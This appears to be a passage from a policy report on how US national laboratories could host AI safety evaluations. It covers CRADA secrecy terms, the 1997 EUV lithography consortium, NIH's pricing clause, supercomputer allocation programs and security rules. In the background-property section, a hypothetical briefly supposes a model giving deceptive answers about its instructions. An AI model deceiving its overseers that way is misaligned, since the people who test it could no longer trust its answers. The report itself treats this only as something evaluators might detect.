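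NIST's practice is relevant because CAISI also uses CRADAs. In its published answers for prospective partners, NIST offers to protect results for up to one year if its lead scientist thinks this appropriate. Withholding them for up to five years requires an extraordinary case, the laboratory director's approval and a judgment that secrecy is in the public interest. This test is stricter than the statute's. But NIST's summary of its partnership agreements simply gives five years as the maximum for both results and information from the partner.

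Definitions also differ within NIST. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is a NIST center that works with groups of companies. In its *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement*, "Proprietary Information" can include data created under the agreement. The pathogen finding would be a result under DOE's model, but it might be proprietary from the start under this template. NIST's general template, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), lets the parties set out exceptions to its terms, so a developer and NIST could agree on either definition.

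Some public record should remain no matter what the parties mark as protected. DOE's model agreement calls for an abstract suitable for public release at the start and a final report at the end. The department can withhold a marked report until its protection expires, so outsiders may know for years that a laboratory studied an AI model without knowing what the laboratory found.

Publicity clauses can further limit what is made public. The National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), the only national laboratory that DOE runs itself, uses a template agreement that requires a partner's written approval for press releases naming that partner (NETL's *Short Form CRADA* (2026)). The clause concerns promotion, so it shouldn't prevent a scientific paper from naming the AI model, but a press release about the paper might need approval.

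### Background property, liability and leaving early

Background intellectual property is what each side owned before the work or developed separately from it. Under NETL's agreement, the parties list this property in an annex, keep each other's property confidential, and use it only for research in the statement of work. Under that last limit, if a team testing a model on chemistry noticed that it gave deceptive answers about its instructions, the team would have no clear right to investigate unless the statement of work was broad enough.

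Weights are hard to classify under this scheme because DOE and NETL both exclude trade secrets from their definition of intellectual property. DOE advises parties to write any software they want to keep secret into the definition of proprietary information, and suggests that a separate software license may be appropriate. The developer can also require the laboratory to return or destroy its copy of the weights when the work ends.

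A laboratory has no authority to promise that it will keep the developer's secrets from the government. Federal employees may see proprietary information because the Trade Secrets Act already forbids them to disclose it. The developer can ask that only DOE staff who need the material view it, and only at the laboratory. DOE can also send protected results to its other facilities for government use. A finding that the public can't see for five years may therefore still reach officials who could act on it.

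DOE's model agreement requires the partner to cover the government's and the contractor's costs if a product based on the work injures someone or damages property, unless the laboratory's or the government's own negligence caused the harm. A large developer could accept this risk more easily than a small nonprofit, and many state universities can't legally accept it.

The 2026 DOE order allows exceptions to the liability clause when the partner has no legal power to make the promise it requires, or when the work is non-commercial and in the public domain. An evaluator that commits to publishing everything therefore has a better chance of avoiding the clause.

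Under the model agreement, neither the government nor the contractor is liable for "special, consequential, or incidental damages" attributed to the research. If a developer's model weights leaked from the laboratory, the developer's main loss would probably be future business, and this clause might prevent it from recovering that loss. The developer therefore has good reason to negotiate the clause before lending a model.

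Either party can end the agreement early. DOE's model agreement leaves the notice period blank, and NETL sets it at 30 days. A developer alarmed by early results could therefore withdraw its AI model within about a month. It couldn't erase the results, because the confidentiality rules stay the same and a DOE contractor must still file a final report. But nobody could repeat the test to check the results, so they would be easier to dismiss.

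### Is testing research?

The statute covers "research or development" but defines neither word. Its list of facilities that count as laboratories mentions research and development separately from the "production, maintenance, testing, or dismantlement" of nuclear weapons, which could mean that testing is neither research nor development. This is weak evidence, since the passage concerns weapons plants and doesn't describe what a CRADA may contain.

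Naval Postgraduate School's *CRADAs*, however, describes a limited-purpose agreement under the same statute for exchanging existing equipment, data or material. Each side uses what it receives for its own research, testing or evaluation, and the two sides do no joint work. A developer could in principle lend a model on similar terms.

DOE's 2016 order required the partner to collaborate and not just supply money or equipment, so a developer that sent over its weights and waited for a report wouldn't have qualified. The 2026 order dropped this wording. The partner must now contribute money, staff, property or other resources toward the research, and lending the model would seem to be enough. Individual laboratories may still ask for more, as Berkeley Lab does.

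A study of whether fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities is clearly research, but running the same fixed set of questions on every new model looks more like a service. A laboratory could probably justify a CRADA for that testing if the project also tried to improve the test, but a strategic partnership project, in which a customer pays for the work, would suit it better.

The customer must pay the full cost under the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Terms governing Strategic Partnership Projects*, and DOE can add an administrative charge of up to 3%. The work must be consistent with the laboratory's mission and not interfere with DOE's own programs. It also may not put the laboratory in direct competition with American private companies, according to DOE's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026). The DOE Office of Science's *Strategic Partnership Projects Policy in the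 Office of Science* traces this limit to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened the laboratories to outsiders when private facilities were unavailable.

The competition rule could exclude much ordinary evaluation. Private organizations already test models through APIs for a fee, and a laboratory that offered the same service would compete with the American ones. Tests that need nuclear secrets or a very large computer would be less likely to break the rule, because few private evaluators could run them.

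Control of the results is the larger difficulty, because the CRADA's five-year limit on secrecy doesn't apply. A developer that pays for a test of its own product may decide whether anyone else ever sees the results.

A foundation or an independent research group could be the customer instead, and could then publish the results it paid for. It would have to raise the full cost, whereas a CRADA partner might get the computing for free.

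## What did earlier CRADAs with industry achieve, and where did they go wrong?

In DOE's best-known CRADA, which began in 1997, a group of chipmakers led by Intel paid the full cost of work at three national laboratories to develop a new way of printing computer chips. Chipmakers now use the technology to print the most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company sells the machines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, has had different problems with its partners, mostly over drug prices and who profits from the drugs.

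### The lithography agreement

In lithography, chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Light can't print features much smaller than its wavelength, so in the 1990s the industry was looking for light with a shorter wavelength than the ultraviolet it already used. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light was one of several candidates, but it was difficult to use. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine must work in a vacuum and steer the light with nearly flawless mirrors.

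Researchers at the Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley laboratories had worked on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography with public money until DOE cut the program. Intel then paid to keep the teams together, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). In 1997, Intel formed EUV LLC with Motorola and AMD to take over the funding.

According to several accounts, the consortium gave the laboratories $250 million. But at the launch, recorded in Intel's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Conference Call* (1997), Energy Secretary Federico Peña said the companies would pay $130 million toward the laboratories' expenses and contribute another $120 million in materials, equipment and their own staff. Sandia and Livermore would each receive 45% of the funding and Berkeley 10%. Industry covered the whole cost from then on, but the agreement's opponents objected mainly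 that taxpayers had paid for much of the earlier research.

The consortium got exclusive use of the inventions for EUV lithography, and the laboratories kept the rights for other purposes. DOE could also use the EUV inventions for defense without paying royalties. So large companies were willing to pay for research without owning everything that came out of it. A laboratory that wants to keep a new testing method available to other evaluators could cite this precedent.

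**The fight over foreign toolmakers.** Intel and its partners made chips, not lithography machines, so they planned to license the technology to companies that did. Dunn reported in *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question* that toolmakers would have to build the machines in the United States and at first deliver them only to consortium members. But most of the capable toolmakers were foreign. Schacht and McLoughlin put Japan's Nikon and Canon at 50% and 29% of the world market and ASML of the Netherlands at 10%. All the American firms together had less than 10%.

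The first reporter's question at the launch was how DOE would stop the program from entrenching the Japanese. Peña answered that any foreign company would have to manufacture in the United States for the first two years. This didn't satisfy Arthur Zafiropoulo, president of the small American toolmaker Ultratech Stepper, who predicted that choosing a foreign company would destroy the country's lithography business. Members of Congress took up the complaint and sent Peña 23 questions, according to Physics Today's *Political Currents in EUV Technology*. The department replied that foreign researchers would have no access to its laboratories.

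Supporters argued that the consortium was paying, so it could choose the best suppliers. Opponents replied that a foreign competitor shouldn't get technology that American taxpayers had funded. The CRADA statute couldn't settle this, because it gives preference to American manufacturing but doesn't exclude foreign companies.

Nikon withdrew in 1998. *Physics Today* says Nikon chose to leave to avoid a political fight, but a former head of the consortium, quoted by VerWey, wrote that the government would have blocked licenses to Japanese suppliers anyway. Intel licensed two American firms, Silicon Valley Group and Ultratech. ASML joined in June 1999, as Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) reported. In return, it promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, buy 55% of the parts for its future EUV machines from American suppliers, and share its EUV research.

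In April 2001 the partners unveiled the first full-scale prototype, assembled at Sandia's California site. Micron, Infineon and IBM had joined by then, according to Intel's *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-Making Machine* (2001). The partners later extended the CRADA to 2005 and authorized up to $65 million more, as Sandia Lab News' *EUVL CRADA extended to 2005* reported.

ASML bought Silicon Valley Group's lithography business in 2001, which in VerWey's account left the United States without a lithography toolmaker. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. Intel's cofounder Gordon Moore had said at the launch that the industry would need the technology by about 2002, but ASML didn't ship its first production machine until 2013, and the first products with EUV-printed chips didn't appear until 2019. Toolmakers had expected to sell the machines for $15 million to $20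 million each, but by 2023 one cost about $350 million.

The CRADA succeeded technically, as the laboratories delivered a machine that many experts had thought impossible. Getting from the prototype to a factory, however, took far more money than the CRADA had provided. In 2012 alone, ASML's customers agreed to invest $6 billion in the company, $4 billion of it from Intel. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC nevertheless shipped products made with EUV before Intel did.

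The political result is harder to judge. Congress had worried about Japanese dominance, but a Dutch company ended up with a monopoly. The former head of the consortium blames the lack of competition on the exclusion of Japanese companies. That may be partly right, but Nikon and Canon had their own EUV programs and struggled with the same technical problems and costs, so those programs might have failed even with a license. *National Technology Policy in Global Markets* (2000) considered this CRADA better designed than earlier ones but still found political and economic goals hard to balance.

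Livermore has since worked with ASML, the winner, under a CRADA, using its computers to simulate the plasma that produces EUV light, I-Connect007 reported. The Department of Commerce will also invest up to $150 million in xLight, an American startup that has a different light source and could challenge ASML, according to *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source* (van Gerven, 2025).

ASML's promises also show a problem with asking a partner to commit years ahead. They concerned machines that ASML first shipped for production 14 years later, after the consortium had closed in 2004. If an AI developer promised a laboratory access to its next three models, the agreement would have to last long enough for someone to enforce the promise.

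### The NIH pricing clause

In 1989 NIH began putting a "reasonable pricing" clause in its standard CRADAs and exclusive licenses to get a public benefit from them. The change followed anger in Congress and among the public over the AIDS drug AZT, which government scientists had helped develop and which went on sale in 1987 at $8,000 to $10,000 per patient per year. NIH had no CRADA or exclusive license for AZT itself.

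The clause called for a "reasonable relationship" between a product's price, the public investment in it and public health needs. NIH could require the company to support its price with evidence, but under the standard license the government couldn't set prices. The clause also applied only to products under an exclusive NIH license. Industry complained about it for six years before NIH dropped it in April 1995. None of the six products developed under NIH's CRADAs by then had an exclusive license, so the clause hadn't applied to any of them.

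NIH Director Harold Varmus said the clause had driven companies away from useful collaborations. Those who agree point out that NIH signed 32 CRADAs in 1995, 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997. These figures are correct, but they include materials CRADAs, a new kind of agreement that NIH introduced in 1996 and that resembles the simpler contracts scientists use to obtain research materials from a company. *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* (Love, 2021) counts the two kinds separately. Love works for Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, but the counts are NIH's own.

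| Fiscal year | Standard CRADAs | Materials CRADAs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 10 | – | 10 |
| 1988 | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1989 (clause adopted) | 42 | – | 42 |
| 1990 | 32 | – | 32 |
| 1991 | 26 | – | 26 |
| 1992 | 30 | – | 30 |
| 1993 | 41 | – | 41 |
| 1994 | 31 | – | 31 |
| 1995 (clause dropped) | 32 | – | 32 |
| 1996 | 44 | 43 | 87 |
| 1997 | 32 | 121 | 153 |
| 1998 | 43 | 106 | 149 |
| 1999 | 48 | 78 | 126 |
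| 2000 | 34 | 75 | 109 |

Nearly all of the jump comes from the new category. Standard CRADAs rose to 44 in 1996 but fell in 1997 to 32, the annual average for 1990 to 1995. They averaged 40 a year from 1996 to 2000, about a quarter more than in the earlier period. NIH's average budget grew by half between the two periods, so the agency signed fewer standard CRADAs per dollar of its budget after it dropped the clause.

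Love fairly concludes that these numbers are not compelling evidence that the clause discouraged companies, but they don't show that it was harmless either. The number of agreements had roughly doubled every year up to 1989 and then stopped growing just as the clause came in. Growth from such a small base would have slowed eventually, so the timing could be a coincidence. In 1994 Barbara McGarey, an official in NIH's technology transfer office, said the numbers weren't falling but that this didn't prove the clause had no effect, according to BioWorld's *The reasonable pricing clause controversy*.

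The trade publication Pink Sheet also reported that Merck was understood to have told NIH it would sign no CRADA containing the clause, and that Pfizer wanted it deleted from one. NIH scientists complained that companies had become reluctant even to supply research materials. If they were right, some of the 121 materials CRADAs in 1997 may have been for materials that companies had previously held back, rather than old contracts under a new name. Checking this would require the number of materials contracts NIH signed before 1996, which Love's figures don't include.

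The redefinition accounts for most of the increase. The clause probably deterred a few companies, but nobody has shown that it deterred many.

A laboratory that insisted on publishing its findings would also be attaching a public-interest condition, and an AI developer could refuse to sign, as Merck reportedly did. But a publication clause can be much clearer than the pricing clause was. A company that signed with NIH in 1990 couldn't know what price an official would consider reasonable ten years later. A publication clause can specify in advance what the laboratory will publish, when, and what the developer may remove.

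Under its CRADA policy, NIH considers publishing results fundamental to its mission and allows only reasonable confidentiality and brief delays. Companies still sign these agreements, and NIH concluded 74 standard CRADAs in 2019 and 58 in 2020. This is only modest evidence that an AI developer would accept the same rule, because drug companies often want their results published.

The pricing clause had another weakness. Only NIH's parent department and the Bureau of Mines used one, so a company that disliked it could often work with another agency instead. A publication clause could have the same problem. If one national laboratory insisted on publication and another offered more secrecy, a developer would choose the second. A common rule for all the DOE laboratories would prevent this.

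### Taxol, Moderna and the value of results

Taxol is a cancer drug originally from the Pacific yew tree. In 1991 NIH signed a CRADA with the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb to bring it to market. The company had to develop a manufacturing process but owed NIH no royalties. In 1996, three years after the drug went on sale, the company agreed to pay a 0.5% royalty.

Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), later totaled the spending on Taxol and the revenue from it. According to California Healthline's *NIH Received Few Royalties From Development of Taxol, GAO Report Finds*, NIH spent $484 million on Taxol research between 1977 and 2002, and the company spent about $1 billion on development. Sales reached $9 billion, of which NIH received $35 million in royalties, or about 0.4%.

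GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2003) found that the government's financial benefits from Taxol had been limited, even though the partnership's research results were critical to the drug's commercial uses. According to The Scientist's *NIH censured for Taxol deal*, NIH responded that the auditors had failed to count all the public benefits of its basic research. NIH has a point, since its job is to improve health and patients did get the drug, but it had done little to influence the price. The pricing clause was in force when NIH signed the CRADA, but by the agency's own description it didn't apply to Taxol because it covered only exclusively licensed products.

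Florida State University, which held a patent on a way of making Taxol that required less yew, earned far more than NIH. It collected about 4.2% of worldwide sales, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, or about $65 million in 2000 alone, nearly twice what NIH received in total. A patent holder can refuse permission until it gets acceptable terms, whereas a research agency that mainly contributes data loses most of its bargaining power once its partner has the data.

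A laboratory that tests AI models would be in NIH's position, because its main product would also be data. It would have little reason to seek royalties, but it would need the right to publish and enough time with the model. It should obtain both before it gives the developer any results.

NIH and Moderna disputed both credit and money. *After long delay, Moderna pays NIH for COVID vaccine technique* (2023) reports that Moderna sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of its COVID-19 vaccine before paying for a chemical technique from government-funded research. Moderna then made a $400 million "catch-up payment" under a license that also provides for royalties, according to Fierce Pharma's *Moderna pays US government $400M catch-up payment under new COVID-19 vaccine license*.

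That payment did not settle who had invented the vaccine's central component, a genetic sequence that prompts the immune response. Both sides claimed it. CBS News' *Moderna offers NIH co-ownership of COVID vaccine patent amid dispute with government* reported that Moderna said it had offered to make NIH a co-owner of some of the patent applications. The two still disagreed in February 2023. The dispute mattered beyond scientific credit because co-ownership might have let the government license other manufacturers.

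Evaluators and developers could similarly argue over who found a flaw in a model, because whether the laboratory can publish the flaw may depend on who found it. A laboratory could protect itself by asking the developer to list the flaws it already knows about before testing begins, and by keeping dated records of every test.

### Delays, dependence and what the audits covered

A 1988 GAO report on obstacles to technology transfer was part of the evidence that DOE headquarters was holding up agreements. In 1994 GAO reviewed ten CRADAs and found that they had led to new products and scientific advances and had helped the agencies with their own missions. But the agencies had chosen the ten as successes, and GAO warned that they might not be typical. According to Schacht and McLoughlin, nobody had independently evaluated CRADAs across the government by January 1998, partly because agencies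 had no common measure of success. A prospective partner can therefore learn from the audits what a good CRADA can achieve, but not how often CRADAs fail.

DOE's rules in 1998 gave the department up to 90 days to review a project's work statement, or 30 if the partner was a small business, and another 30 to review the agreement. The lithography CRADA took four months to negotiate, even though the laboratories' negotiator reported good will on all sides and the researchers had already worked together under earlier agreements. Four months is too long for evaluators who get a frontier model only weeks before its launch, so the laboratory and the developer would need an agreement already in force that covered future models.

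Dependence on one partner is another risk. NIH's policy lists several measures of it, including the share of a laboratory's resources that comes from CRADAs, the time each investigator spends on them, and the number of CRADAs one company has with the same laboratory. The lithography project would have scored high on some of these. It employed about 100 people full-time, and a Sandia official described the consortium as "a single customer". *Physics Today* reported that DOE had welcomed the money as a way to save jobs at Sandia and Livermore, where the end of the Cold War had reduced demand for weapons research.

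This dependence probably did little harm in the lithography project, because the laboratories didn't have to tell the public whether Intel's products were safe. The dependence would matter far more if a single AI developer paid 100 salaries at the laboratory that tested its models. DOE headquarters reviews CRADAs partly to guard against undue influence on a laboratory, but headquarters would also have an interest in protecting those jobs.

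### When the result is bad news

The lithography partners argued about who would profit if the project succeeded, but they all wanted it to succeed, which made honest testing easy. *"Superchips" Partnership Teams Intel and Three National Labs* (Bashor, 1997) reports that Berkeley's scientists measured the mirrors Livermore supplied and had to approve them before they went into a machine. Livermore had good reason to want any flaws found, because a flawed mirror would have ruined the machine.

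An AI developer also benefits from learning that its model is dangerous, as long as it learns this privately and can fix the problem. Its interests conflict with the laboratory's when the laboratory wants to tell anyone else. Lithography researchers could discuss their failures at conferences. In 2005, when no company had an EUV machine in commercial production, one keynote speaker predicted that nobody would ever make money printing chips with EUV. But an AI developer could lose customers within days of a report that its popular chatbot helps beginners make a pathogen.

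Drug trials are a closer comparison because they can show that a partner's product doesn't work, as NIH's trials of Taxol might have. But Bristol-Myers Squibb couldn't have sold the drug without giving regulators evidence from trials, so it had a strong reason to complete them. An AI developer that expected a bad result could end the CRADA and release the model anyway.

It is also harder for outsiders to tell whether an evaluation has succeeded. A lithography machine works if it prints working circuits, but an evaluation that finds no danger may have been too weak to detect it. Outsiders can judge this only if they know the evaluators' methods and level of access.

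The consortium may be the part of the lithography project most worth copying. Intel, Motorola and AMD were rivals, but they shared the cost of a machine they all needed. Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, expected them to use it afterwards to "beat each other over the head in the marketplace", according to Sandia Lab News' *Extreme excitement*. AI developers could likewise pay jointly for better testing methods, and a laboratory with six sponsors could risk offending one of them. The laboratory would still need control over the tests, because AI developers might all prefer a test that is easy to pass, whereas the chipmakers all wanted a machine that worked.

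## How do government user facilities decide who gets in and on what terms?

Laboratories negotiate CRADAs one at a time, but outside researchers rarely need one to use a DOE supercomputer. Their university or company signs a standard user agreement, which is quick because hardly anyone may change its terms. The researchers then compete for time, and outside scientists judge the largest requests. Safety research could use both the standard agreement and the outside review. However, the agreement is written for users who bring their own material or ordinary software, which does not describe a closed AI model.

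### Free and open, or paid and private

DOE's free agreement for open results and its paid agreement for private ones also differ on inventions and liability. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), the supercomputer center at Berkeley Lab, publishes its versions as the *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2016) and the *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016). Brookhaven National Laboratory, another DOE laboratory, offers a hybrid called the *Open Data User Agreement* (2009), under which the user pays but the results stay open.

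| | Free agreement | Paid agreement | Brookhaven's hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Nothing for ordinary use | Full cost, in advance | Full cost, in advance |
| Results | The government may disclose them | The user may keep them private, apart from an agreed list | The government may disclose them |
| User's inventions | The user may own them, but the government gets a free license | The user may own them | The user may own them |
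| Trade secrets the user brings in | At the user's own risk | Protected if the user marks them and removes them on time | At the user's own risk |
| Injury or damage | The user pays for its own negligence | The user pays unless the laboratory or government was at fault | The user pays unless the laboratory or government was at fault |

Under the free agreement, the government gets "unlimited rights" in the technical data that the user produces or specifically uses in the work, which means it may copy and disclose the data for any purpose and let others do the same. The user can't mark results as proprietary. The laboratory and the user send each other drafts 14 days before publication, but neither can veto the other's paper.

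Users who agree to open results don't always have to publish a paper. SLAC's *DOE Non-Proprietary User Agreement Required to Access National User Facilities* (2022), a guide from DOE's accelerator laboratory in California, tells users that they must publish, but NERSC's contract requires only a non-proprietary report at the end. Under NERSC's terms, a team that found something embarrassing to its sponsor could submit a report with little detail and publish nothing.

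A paying user can mark its results as proprietary, which bars the government and laboratory from disclosing them to outsiders, though they can challenge the marking. If the user leaves data on the machine after the agreement ends, the government gets unlimited rights in most of it. Even for proprietary work, the project's title and scope are public, and the two sides must agree on a "meaningful list of research results and data" for release.

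**Inventions.** By default, DOE can claim title to inventions from its arrangements with outsiders, even when the outsiders receive no federal money. It gives up this claim for whole categories of users through class waivers. Under the free agreement, users may own their inventions, but the government gets a free license and can in some cases require the owner to license them to others. The owner must also give preference to American industry.

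DOE's *Class Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights* (2008) exempts paying users from all of these conditions. The department reasoned that these users fund their own research and don't draw on the laboratory's expertise, while their fees reduce the cost of running the facility. It also expected to give up little, because in its experience paying users come to measure a material or confirm earlier work and don't invent anything. Someone running an established test on a new AI model would fit that description well.

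The waiver covers only users who don't collaborate with laboratory scientists. Staff may operate a machine for a paying user, but a developer that wanted the laboratory's biologists to help design an experiment would need a CRADA or some other contract. For an independent evaluator, the free agreement has an advantage over a CRADA because it gives nobody an option to exclusively license a testing method that laboratory staff invent.

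**Terms that only DOE can change.** NERSC marks most clauses in its contracts with three asterisks, including those on liability, patents, data, computer security and termination. The laboratory can't change these without approval from a DOE contracting officer, and NERSC warns users that asking will probably delay their access. The laboratory can make minor changes to the other clauses, such as the length of the agreement. SLAC allows no changes, and warns that public institutions needing a different liability clause probably won't get access. Users who can't accept the standard terms can seek a CRADA or a strategic partnership project instead.

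Under Brookhaven's hybrid contract, a company keeps its inventions on the same generous terms as other paying users, but the government may publish the data. An AI developer could likewise pay the full cost of a safety test without gaining the right to hide the results. However, the contract doesn't require anyone to publish more than a non-proprietary report, and it doesn't protect secrets the developer brings in.

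### How an application becomes machine time

A user agreement doesn't include computing time. Researchers can apply for time at Oak Ridge and Argonne, whose machines include Frontier and Aurora, through three programs. The largest is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) serves DOE's priorities, and the directors of the two computing centers give out the rest at their discretion. All three programs measure time in node-hours. A node-hour is the use of one node (a single computer within the larger machine) for one hour.

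| Program | Share of time | Who chooses | Size of award | Latest published round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | Peer reviewers, then laboratory managers, with DOE approval | Median of 700,000 node-hours on Frontier | 75 awards from 142 proposals for 2026 |
| ALCC | 30% | DOE's Office of Science | Average of about 680,000 node-hours across all machines | 56 awards for 2025–26 |
| Director's discretion | 10% | Directors of the computing centers | Up to thousands of node-hours | Open all year |

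Most of these figures come from *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026). The ALCC average comes from DOE's *Department of Energy Awards 38 Million Node-Hours of Computing Time* (2025). For 2026–27, DOE's *Call for Proposals* estimates that ALCC will have 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora.

Suppose a university team wants INCITE time on Frontier to study a trillion-parameter model that anyone can download. The team first asks the center's director for a small starter allocation to show that its software runs well on the machine. It must ask at least two months before the INCITE deadline, which was June 15 for time in 2027. Getting the software to run well could take substantial work, because Frontier uses AMD chips and Aurora uses Intel's, while many AI tools are written for Nvidia's. INCITE doesn't let a project move hours from one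 machine to another.

The team then submits a proposal with up to 15 pages of argument. The team can be from any country and have any source of funding, but it must show that its project could have a large impact and can't be done elsewhere. Panels of scientists judge the proposal's merit over about four months, with a separate data and AI panel where appropriate. Staff at the computing centers check whether the team is technically ready. A committee of managers from the centers selects the projects, and DOE must approve the selection.

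INCITE was due to notify applicants for 2027 in November 2026, and awarded time starts on February 1, 2027. Each participating institution must sign a user agreement before its researchers can log in, according to INCITE's call for proposals. At Oak Ridge, the lead researcher must also sign a form accepting export-control duties, and the center reviews the project description for export restrictions before it processes any accounts, according to OLCF's *Industry Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024).

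For 2026, INCITE accepted 46% of new proposals and 19 of 20 renewals. Reviewers rated 88% of all proposals as meritorious, so many were rejected despite good reviews. Applicants asked for about 2.2 times the Frontier time available. Berrill and colleagues value an average award at several million dollars, so a handful of awards together are worth more than CAISI receives in a year.

Most safety evaluations would be too small for INCITE, which suggests that projects asking for less than 20% of an average award, or about 165,000 node-hours on Frontier, may belong in another program. The agent evaluation worked out earlier needed 25 accelerators for 400 hours. Five Frontier nodes have enough memory for the same job and would use 2,000 node-hours at the same speed. Even if Frontier's older chips took five times as long, the job would use only 10,000.

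The job's structure is also a poor fit for INCITE. An agent evaluation consists of many separate attempts that don't need one enormous machine, and Berrill and colleagues advise that INCITE will probably reject work that could be split up and run on a smaller computer in reasonable time. A large study of how dangerous behavior arises during training would have a better chance.

The directors' discretionary time suits an evaluation better than INCITE does. Its awards are about the right size, and researchers can apply year-round, whereas INCITE takes more than seven months from deadline to first use. An evaluator with three weeks before a model's release couldn't use INCITE unless it already had an award that covered future models. But the director of a laboratory's computing center chooses the discretionary projects, so a laboratory that wanted to please a developer could turn an evaluator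 down without any outside scientist seeing the proposal.

ALCC falls between the two. DOE's *Proposal Submission Information* lists ALCC's aims as supporting DOE's mission, responding to national emergencies and bringing in new kinds of users. Safety research could plausibly meet the first or third aim. ALCC now accepts requests for up to three years, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). But it takes back part of any unused time twice during the year, so a team waiting for a developer to finish its model could lose hours.

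NERSC runs its own competition for time on its supercomputer, Perlmutter, and requires proposals to support the mission of DOE's Office of Science. A safety team would have to explain how its work helps that office's science.

### Nationality and security checks

INCITE is open to foreign researchers. For 2026, a team led from the Sorbonne in Paris received 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora for drug research, according to project summaries from INCITE (2026). But rules on access to the laboratories have tightened. Berkeley Lab told its staff that, since late 2025, people from countries on DOE's sensitive list have needed the department's approval before they visit or take up an appointment. Jefferson Lab (2025), a nuclear physics laboratory, warned of longer vetting for nationals of Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Syria, Belarus, Russia and China.

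In March 2026, DOE (2026) issued Order 142.3C on foreign nationals. It requires a counterintelligence risk assessment for certain visitors and longer-term guests, and it applies Congress's ban on citizens of some countries at specified facilities. *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, have introduced a bill to limit access further, citing more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year.

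Researchers who only work remotely may get access more easily. The National Laboratory of the Rockies generally lets foreign nationals use its computers from the United States or abroad, but its *Appropriate Use Policy* excludes citizens of several sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea. The policy doesn't list China among them. Other laboratories may be stricter, and AI research groups often have Chinese members, so a team should check a laboratory's nationality rules before designing a project around its machine.

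The subject of the research can also trigger a review. Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects* includes export-controlled topics and information about vulnerabilities in computer systems. A team testing whether a model could find unknown software flaws might produce such information. Its foreign members would then need clearance before starting work, even if they could have studied the model's political bias without it.

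Some safety tests can't run on these machines. NERSC prohibits users from storing or working with classified information and from using its computers to design or develop nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Berrill and colleagues describe INCITE's ban as broader, covering any information about developing such weapons. If an evaluator asks a model how to make a pathogen more infectious and the model answers correctly, the evaluator has a valuable result but has probably also put forbidden information on the computer. The problem is the same whether the model is downloadable or closed.

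### NAIRR and the British AI Research Resource

The United States also has a program built for AI research, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). This pilot, led by the National Science Foundation, connects researchers with computing from government and companies. It has supported more than 700 projects in two years, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). Through the pilot, Nvidia gives researchers at least four of its DGX computers for at least a month.

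That is a better size for an evaluator than an INCITE award. A recent DGX system has eight accelerators with at least 80 GB each, so four systems can run the trillion-parameter model at full precision. In a 30-day month, four systems provide about 23,000 accelerator-hours, more than twice what the agent evaluation needs. Much independent safety research on open-weight models therefore doesn't need a national laboratory. However, NAIRR can't supply a closed model, and some of its computing comes from a company that sells chips to AI developers.

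Britain's AI Research Resource consists of public supercomputers, chiefly Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. When the government founded its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023, it promised the institute priority access. It thus reserved a place for safety testing in advance, while an American team has to compete for one. But the priority belongs to a government body, so a British university group that wants to check the institute's work doesn't automatically benefit.

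### How much computing goes to safety research?

DOE's programs sort projects by scientific field, which makes it hard to measure how much AI safety research they support. INCITE's list of topics includes "Data and AI" but not AI safety. Of the ten awards that INCITE (2025) highlighted for 2026, five use AI or machine learning for scientific problems, such as designing proteins or predicting how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor. None of the ten studies whether an AI model is dangerous. INCITE chose these ten to highlight from 75 projects, so the other 65 may include safety research.

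DOE has also provided computing time for its own large model. In its 2025 awards, INCITE gave Rick Stevens of Argonne 770,000 node-hours on Aurora, plus 150,000 on an older machine, to do science with AuroraGPT. Because Argonne built the model, nobody had to negotiate with an outside developer.

The people who choose the projects have no obligation to support safety work. INCITE's reviewers compare proposals by their likely impact, and a physicist may see the value of a better battery more easily than that of a test for deception. DOE could reserve time for safety research without a new law or program. In 2022 INCITE began reserving 10% of its time for early-career researchers. Reserving 1% for safety research would have provided 370,000 node-hours on Frontier in 2026, enough to run the agent evaluation at least 37 times.

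NAIRR's first call for projects, in 2024, named safe, secure and trustworthy AI as a focus. The work TechNews describes two years later is mostly in other sciences, including protein prediction, disease surveillance and energy materials. A program can evidently favor safety research when its leaders want it to, but its priorities may change later.

### When the model belongs to someone else

Suppose a developer lends a university team the weights of a closed model, and the team wants to load them onto a NERSC machine under the free agreement. The weights are technical data that the team would specifically use in its work, so the government would get the right to disclose them and let other people run the model. Marking the weights wouldn't prevent this, because trade secrets that a user brings in count as ordinary technical data "regardless how it is marked".

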